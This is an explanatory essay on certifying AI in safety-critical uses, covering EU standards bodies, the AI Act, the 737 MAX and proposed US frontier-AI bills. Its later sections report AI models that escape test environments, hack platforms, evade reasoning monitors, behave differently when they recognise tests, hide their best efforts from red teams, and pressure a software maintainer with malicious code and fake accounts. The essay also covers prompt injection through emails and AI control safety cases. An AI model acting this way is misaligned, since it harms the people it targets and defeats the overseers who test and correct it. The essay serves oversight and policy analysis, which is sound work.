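An international standards committee is made up of national committees, which appoint experts to small working groups. The experts write a draft, and the national committees comment and vote on it, a process that takes years. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reported that the new edition had just gone out for comments, due by January 2023. The final vote closed almost four years later.

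ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity. To pass, a draft standard needs two-thirds of the participating countries' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes cast against it. Experts who cannot agree on a subject may cover it only briefly or leave it out. According to Ladkin, almost everyone thought that IEC 61508 contained too little on judging software by its service record, but they disagreed about what to add. A German committee he had chaired on the question broke up.

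A technical report is easier to agree on than a standard because it needs only a simple majority and companies can ignore passages they dislike. It also gives engineers a common vocabulary before anyone has to comply. TR 5469 needed this stage. The German experts reported disagreement about basing its three classes on safety standards, since those standards' failure to deal with AI was the reason for the report.

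According to Myklebust and colleagues, the technical report leads to a technical specification with requirements, TS 22440, and then to a European standard that the EU can recognise in law. They expected certification bodies to "require" even the technical report in practice.

Employers generally pay for their experts' time, and national standards bodies often charge membership fees. This favours large companies, especially those with offices in several countries. The EU tries to compensate with grants. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman that these averaged €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. The grants cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part.

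### How the AI Act reaches safety components

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but most of its rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. AI can count as high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as a safety component in road traffic management or electricity supply. It can also count as high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. The Act's requirements include risk management, control of the training data, human oversight and accuracy.

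In July 2026 the EU changed both the scope and the deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives these dates:

| Where the AI is used | How the requirements apply | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as electricity supply | directly | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices and lifts | directly, though the Commission may waive requirements that the product's own law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
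| Machinery | through the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must amend | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, cars and trains | through each sector's own law | no single date | no single date |

Machinery used to be in the second row. Its manufacturers will now follow one law, but the Commission still has to write the Act's AI requirements into that law.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. On a factory robot, a camera network that stops the arm when someone comes near is a safety component. A network that only makes the arm work faster is not, unless its failure would endanger someone. Because the definition depends partly on the stated purpose, a provider has some room to avoid the rules by how it describes a product, but the test of whether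 a failure would endanger someone limits this.

A transitional rule could discourage improvements. A company that sells the first unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, but it loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. A manufacturer with a better version of its network might therefore keep selling the old one, much as American device makers had reason to do before the FDA accepted change control plans.

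### Late standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission checks a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they must show for themselves that they meet the requirements.

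The Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard to appear covers a company's quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The other standards requested for high-risk AI were still in development in October.

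In the Omnibus, the legislators explicitly cited the late standards as one cause of the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The law had been supposed to make the committees produce those standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU mainly gained time and left the excessive demands on high-risk AI in place.

Part of the delay comes from the subject itself. The Commission found an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. When Commission staff reviewed all the European drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee has since set strict time limits for dealing with comments.

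### Did the standards bend to industry?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses large technology companies of dominating the European committee. The campaign group found 143 people who described themselves online as involved in the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together making up 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. One expert said that people from seven countries had backed the same view in a meeting and later turned out to have the same manager.

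These numbers are incomplete. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so the campaign group identified fewer than half, and people who advertise their work on LinkedIn may not be typical. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. But in January 2025 it told the group that industry still had a majority. Whether industry has a majority may depend on who replied to the survey and whether consultants count as independent. The Commission has no official figures, because the committee's membership list gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer.

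The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case in November without finding maladministration but asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

In its defence, the Commission says that the work needs industry's technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Others go further and argue that keeping AI out had become unworkable. Sovrano and Masetti thought IEC 61508 in effect prohibited useful applications, such as using AI to decide when to switch on the heaters that keep railway points free of ice. They overstated the prohibition, since the standard's entry on AI covered only its use for fault correction. But a company that wanted to use a neural network still had no agreed way to justify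 it, and the car industry had shown that manufacturers might go ahead anyway. A standard that permits AI under certain conditions at least gives assessors requirements to check.

The committees mostly left the most restrictive rules in place, which weakens the charge that industry simply got its way. The aviation draft excludes the two most critical levels, the railway grades are unchanged, and the industrial draft offers no route for class III software. The charge is more convincing when applied to how demanding the new requirements will be. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee, told the campaign group that many participants preferred standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. He also said that standards tend to specify a process rather than an outcome, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. A company could then follow every step and still sell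 a network that makes too many mistakes.

### What delegation hid at Boeing

The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had no learned component, shows what an authority can miss when it relies on the manufacturer. The FAA lets selected employees of aircraft makers do part of the certification work on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to examine everything and the maker's staff know the design best.

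The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes killed 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed the FAA's weak oversight and its overly close relationship with Boeing, as Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* recounts.

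The program did what its requirements specified. Boeing erred in its hazard analysis by assuming that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. On that assumption the failure was not catastrophic, so the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency.

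In December 2020 Congress passed a law that keeps delegation but requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The law also protects whistleblowers and penalises managers who interfere with certification staff. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must run formal safety management systems, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains. Since 2022 they have had to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*.

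An authority would depend on the maker even more when certifying a neural network. It can read and question the requirements for a program like MCAS, but much of the evidence about a network lies in the choice of training data, the failed versions and the pictures left out of the test set. An authority that audits only the maker's process, as the Netherlands has proposed for cars, would have to learn about all of these from the maker.

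### Slow change and long service

In *Rational Accidents* (2023), a book about why airliners are safe, the sociologist John Downer argues that no test or calculation could establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Every test simplifies the world, he says, and engineers cannot be certain which simplifications matter. His example in an earlier paper was a test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine. Experts still argued about whether the number, size and speed of the birds matched a real flock.

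Airliners are nevertheless extremely reliable. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly, fly large numbers of similar aircraft for decades, and learn from each accident. On this view, certification gets credit for reliability that comes mostly from experience.

If Downer is right, even a developer who follows the W-shaped process perfectly will not know how reliable a new network is. Confidence would have to come from years of service, with few changes to the network, in jobs where failures do little harm. The FAA's plan to start with frozen networks in low-risk functions fits this view, but frequent retraining does not, because each new version has a shorter service record.

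There are several objections to Downer's account. Learned components can gain experience much faster than airliners did, as Waymo's cars have shown. Developers can also replay recorded incidents to every new version, so some of the experience carries over, although a replay cannot fully show what would have happened if the car had behaved differently. The Airbus A320 is another difficulty, since it introduced digital flight controls in a larger step than Downer's account seems to favour.

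Both sides can cite the 737 MAX. It was a modest revision of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, so slow change did not prevent the crashes. A long safety record may even have made people less suspicious of a new function. Downer could reply that MCAS was new, though Boeing presented it as a small change, so the old aircraft's record was little evidence of whether MCAS was safe.

### Disputes over proof

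In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people came to trust software. He found that mathematicians, logicians and engineers had different ideas of what counted as a proof, and that these differences mattered most when money was involved.

His best-known case is VIPER, a microprocessor that British defence researchers designed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. The researchers and the companies selling VIPER advertised a mathematical proof that its design was correct. Critics pointed out that the proof did not cover every step from the specification to the circuits. One of the companies, Charter Technologies, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 but went into liquidation before a court could decide what "proof" meant.

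MacKenzie's history suggests that people will have similar fights over what it means to have "verified" or "assured" a neural network. The York and Aston groups were already disagreeing about this around 2000, and Ladkin's committee could not settle how to judge even ordinary software from its record. Proof has become less a matter of opinion now that a computer can check every step. This helps with networks like those in ACAS Xu, whose required behaviour engineers can express in numbers, but not with a pedestrian detector, because nobody has a complete specification to prove anything against.

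Arguments about a machine-learned detector will be about data and tests, and in Europe they may well reach the courts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. If a network injures someone after its maker followed a cited standard, lawyers will probably argue about whether the standard required enough evidence.

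## What the record implies for certifying general-purpose AI

The learned components that regulators accepted had narrow jobs, and acceptance came with some or all of these conditions:

- a stated function
- bounded conditions of use
- frozen weights, or changes agreed in advance
- limited authority, or an independent monitor that can overrule the component
- evidence from representative tests
- reporting of failures in service

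A large language model used as an agent is much harder to certify. To work towards a goal, the model picks an action, such as sending an email or running a program, reads the result and picks the next action. Suppose a railway lets an agent run its maintenance office. The agent reads fault reports from level crossings, searches the web for spare parts, orders them and arranges repairs with contractors by email. A narrower version only drafts work orders from a standard fault form and a list of approved parts, and an engineer signs each one.

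| Condition | General agent | Narrowed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated function | fails, because the job is whatever staff ask for | holds |
| Bounded conditions of use | fails, because any web page or email can be an input | mostly holds, though the form has a box for free text |
| Frozen weights or agreed changes | holds if the supplier keeps the same version available | the same |
| Limited authority or a monitor | holds in part: a program can cap spending but cannot recognise a harmful email | holds if the engineer reads what they sign |
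| Representative tests | fails | possible for ordinary mistakes |
| Reporting in service | can hold | can hold |

### What narrowing can fix

Testers cannot count a system's failures unless its function has been stated. A work order for the wrong part is plainly an error, but testers cannot list in advance what would count as an error in running an office. Narrowing the system's function solves this problem, as it did for the diabetes app UpDoc, where the language model handles only the conversation, but it also removes much of what made a general agent attractive.

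However, giving an agent a narrower job does not limit what the underlying model can do. If a contractor's email contains a hidden instruction to cancel a repair, a general agent may follow it. An agent with the narrower job does not receive the email, but someone could type the same instruction into its free-text box.

Operators also cannot list every action they want to forbid. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of agents that had open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Some agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Cyber Daily reported that the tasks had no apparent solution because of a configuration mistake, and that the testers had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people because they had not thought this necessary for models with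 alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Because the conditions were so permissive, the incident is weak evidence of how often a commercial product would do the same, but it shows what can happen when operators leave a limit unstated.

A railway that holds its model's weights can easily freeze them, but one that rents its model depends on the supplier to do so. Even with frozen weights, an agent that keeps notes on its past work can behave differently from one month to the next, which makes it more like NASA's adaptive F-15 controllers than a train detector with frozen weights. The railway could delete the notes after each task, but that would make the agent less useful.

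The monitor is the condition that changes most. Run-time assurance lets certifiers ignore what happens inside a network, as long as the network cannot interfere with the monitor. The F-15's networks could only output numbers, so they could not interfere with the limiter. An agent that writes and runs code might be able to interfere with its monitor. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Certifying an agent this capable would therefore require evidence that it is isolated from its monitor.

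Developers also use other language models to monitor an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Such a monitor can catch things that no simple program could, but nobody can certify it by conventional means. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report published with the model in November 2026, found that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

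### When a model can recognise a test

Relying on test evidence means assuming that a component will behave in use as it did in the test. A frozen train detector gives the same output for the same picture in testing and in use. But a language model can detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as an invented company or a password left in an obvious place, and may behave differently as a result.

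Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software inferred from steering, speed and other signals that an emissions test was under way. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers had written that software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code. Inspecting code would not reveal the same behaviour in a language model, because the model can learn it during training without anyone intending it or writing a line of code for it.

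*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. A year later, Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The November system card reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra.

The effect on the statistics depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it always behaves well when it does, and otherwise fails at rate q. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the failure rate that testers measure is only (1 − a)q. With no failures in n independent runs, the usual calculation puts the measured rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The rate that matters is therefore bounded only by

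q ≤ 3 / (n(1 − a))

For 3,000 runs without a failure, this gives:

| Share of tests recognised | Highest failure rate the tests leave open |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1% |
| 41.1% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | about 10% |
| all | no limit |

The 41.1 per cent figure includes only cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test, so the true share may be higher by an unknown amount. If the figure were complete, the damage would look modest, and a developer could repair it by running more tests.

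The model is also likely to recognise some kinds of test more often than others. A chance to steal data or sabotage a rival is rare in ordinary office work, so a test that offers one may stand out. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 runs give the model a chance to do serious harm, and it recognises 270 of these as tests and none of the others. That is only 9 per cent of all runs, but it leaves just 30 that show whether the model does serious harm when it doesn't recognise a test. Even if all 30 are clean, the failure rate could still be about 10 per cent.

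Developers already correct for a similar problem in tests of dangerous knowledge, where a model may refuse to answer a question it could have answered. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a passage in which OpenAI counts such refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate of ability. The equivalent for tests that a model recognises as tests would be to count them all as failures. That would be safe but useless, since a model with Apollo's figure would fail at least 41 per cent of its tests however it behaved.

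After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A fall that large probably reflects some real improvement. But six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on recognition.

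In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In the incident, an agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful, so an examiner who relied on questions and answers would have been misled.

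Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at spotting the test, or both, and testers cannot tell which from the attack rate alone. Spotting a test could also raise the attack rate, because a model that thinks a hacking test is a game may attack more freely than it would in real life. Testers therefore cannot correct for test awareness by always adjusting the rate in the same direction.

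There are partial remedies for AI models behaving differently when they recognise a test. Car regulators responded to the Volkswagen scandal by measuring emissions on real roads, and AI developers can likewise replay records of real work or monitor agents in use. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns in Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent recognising a test, and misbehaviour rose in some cases. If they found all the relevant patterns, the increase is an estimate of how much misbehaviour the tests had missed because the model recognised them.

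Most of this matters little for the narrowed railway agent. Its likely failures are ordinary mistakes, and engineers can test it on last year's fault forms because next year's will look the same. The problem is worst when someone wants to show that a capable model would not deliberately do harm, because the evidence is then how the model behaves when given the chance.

### Duties and arguments in place of certification

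The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also test them, including with simulated attacks. They must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

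A provider must notify the European Commission but does not need its approval to release a model, although the Commission can later restrict or recall it. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes providers' obligations in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and generally bring in outside evaluators. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas an aircraft maker must meet a failure rate set by the aviation authority.

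Even the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents is uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research group LawAI, applies the Act to the Hugging Face incident and finds important limits. LawAI wants regulators to interpret the law by its purpose so that similar incidents are reported.

Published safety frameworks have become the most common requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around them, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois that combine them with transparency and incident reporting. A company's framework typically names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the protections the company will add if a model acquires them. As with integrity levels, more danger calls for more rigour. But engineers assign an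 integrity level by analysing what a particular product could do if it failed, while a framework grades the model before anyone knows all its uses. The company can also usually rewrite the framework.

Safety cases come closer to certification. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), proposed that developers of the most capable models write them, with a defined scope, safety objectives, arguments and evidence. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the possible arguments into four groups:

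- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but restrictions and monitoring would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one, but it would not try.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. The argument that a capable model can be trusted not to cause harm is weakened most when models recognise tests, because they may behave differently outside them. These limits make control arguments, which rely on safeguards around the model, attractive for current agents. Control is also the closest of the three to run-time assurance.

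*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) works through the example of an AI company that lets an agent work on its internal systems and wants to show that the agent will not smuggle out data. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, makes the agent try as hard as it can to smuggle out data, and the company measures how often the safeguards catch it. The argument needs three claims: that the red team drew out the agent's full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in use as in the test, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the test to actual use. The company then does not need to trust the agent's good behaviour in tests. But the first claim fails if the agent can hold back its best efforts when the red team asks for them.

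In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni and colleagues concluded that many of the assumptions needed in a safety case for models that pursue hidden goals were still open research problems. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies would probably not produce high-assurance safety cases if very capable AI arrived within a few years.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a general belief that the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company that writes a safety case for a model it already plans to sell has a similar reason to find its own argument convincing.

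### What the American bills would accept as proof

By December 2026, American officials were intervening in AI releases without a law written for the purpose. The Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to Lieu's office. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that would replace such improvisation. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

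| Bill | Who tests | What a developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | independent verification organisations | enough for the regulator to approve the model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | government evaluators working inside the companies | that the model meets safety standards set by the government |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | independent verification organisations | the results of an independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards to meet |

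The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the closest to type approval. Hashim and colleagues call it a licensing regime, but it would require permission for each advanced model rather than for the company. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, reaches further into development because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. That would cover a gap in product certification, since the Hugging Face incident happened during testing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

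Approval before release is only as informative as the standard behind it. An airliner's maker knows which failure conditions to analyse and how rare each must be, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for frontier models. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes this the main argument for private verifiers, because testers still cannot say when they have tested enough to call a system safe and the science has to develop quickly. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, likewise prefers a competitive market of verifiers to fixed rules set by lawmakers.

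Verifiers that compete for business may do so by being lenient. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the July version of the bill tried to guard against this by having Congress's audit office report every year on whether the auditors remained independent. The bill also required companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and most of the conditions that triggered a report involved no actual harm. This is sensible if the aim is to learn from near-misses before a disaster happens.

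Government testing has a different weakness. Commenting on an earlier proposal for a pre-release check, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the check can bind only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. But it also argues that with only about five frontier developers to assess, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The 737 MAX supports both points, because the FAA was short of engineers and relied on Boeing's own staff.

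Outside Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked in a coalition letter for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Anthropic circulated a less demanding draft bill. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make dangerous releases even harder to stop. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but without an agreed standard, auditors can mainly check whether a company keeps its own promises.

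### Limits on capability

If nobody can show that a very capable model is safe, a regulator could instead limit how capable models may become. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The SAFE AI Act would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

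On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word that actually comes next, over N words, then

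perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, and unlike most benchmarks, it can keep measuring improvement as models get better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while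 its agents became more dangerous.

UN Regulation 157, which first allowed automated driving at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 130 km/h, is a useful precedent for raising limits in steps. But engineers can relate speed to harm by calculating stopping distance, whereas nobody can yet calculate how a given drop in perplexity changes the chance of a catastrophe. A capability limit would also only postpone the problem of proving safety, because someone would still have to decide which safeguards are adequate for the next step. The extra time could be valuable if researchers use it to develop better evidence.

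### Uses, developers or models

The record best supports certifying specific uses of a model rather than the model itself. The FDA authorised software only for detecting one eye disease, not for examining eyes in general. The same principle would let an assessor approve the railway's narrowed agent without determining what else the model can do. This approach does not protect against uses that nobody submits for certification, such as criminal ones, and it does not cover what happens inside a company before there is a product.

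Licensing developers would reach that earlier stage. CSIS recalls that OpenAI itself once called for licences for powerful models. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* discusses a 2025 bill that called for a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing. Licensing suits a technology whose developers release new versions every few months and hold most of the evidence. European aviation authorities already require approval of both the design organisation and the design, because a well-run company can still produce an unsafe aircraft. Licences could also protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford the paperwork.

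The argument for model approval is strongest for models with downloadable weights. Once a company has published the weights, no authority can recall every copy or make users keep the safeguards, so the last chance to intervene is before release. The argument is weaker for a model that a company runs on its own computers, since the company can withdraw it or add restrictions later. In both cases, the regulator needs some idea of what would count as a pass.

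Sceptics of the comparison with aircraft think that general-purpose AI has no failure condition that testers can look for. A level-crossing barrier has failed if it stays up when a train comes. A correct answer about how a virus spreads may help a doctor or a terrorist, and the model has done the same thing both times. Lawmakers can define the outcome they fear. Anthropic's draft bill applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, and California's law uses similar figures. But testers can't look for such an outcome in a model, because whether it happens depends on what people do with the answer.

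Misuse also means that a low failure rate in random tests doesn't show that a system is safe, however many tests are run. A flaw that affects one input in a billion is close to harmless if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker searches for that input, uses it every time and may publish it.

Certification may still be possible, since security evaluators have certified products against attackers for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer security, they grade a product such as a bank card's chip by the expertise, time and equipment an attacker would need to break it. Evaluators could grade a model's safeguards similarly, by how long skilled people take to get around them. A chip is far easier to evaluate, however, because it has a short list of secrets to protect, whereas a model can discuss almost anything. Such a grade also goes out of date as attackers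 improve, even if the product hasn't changed.
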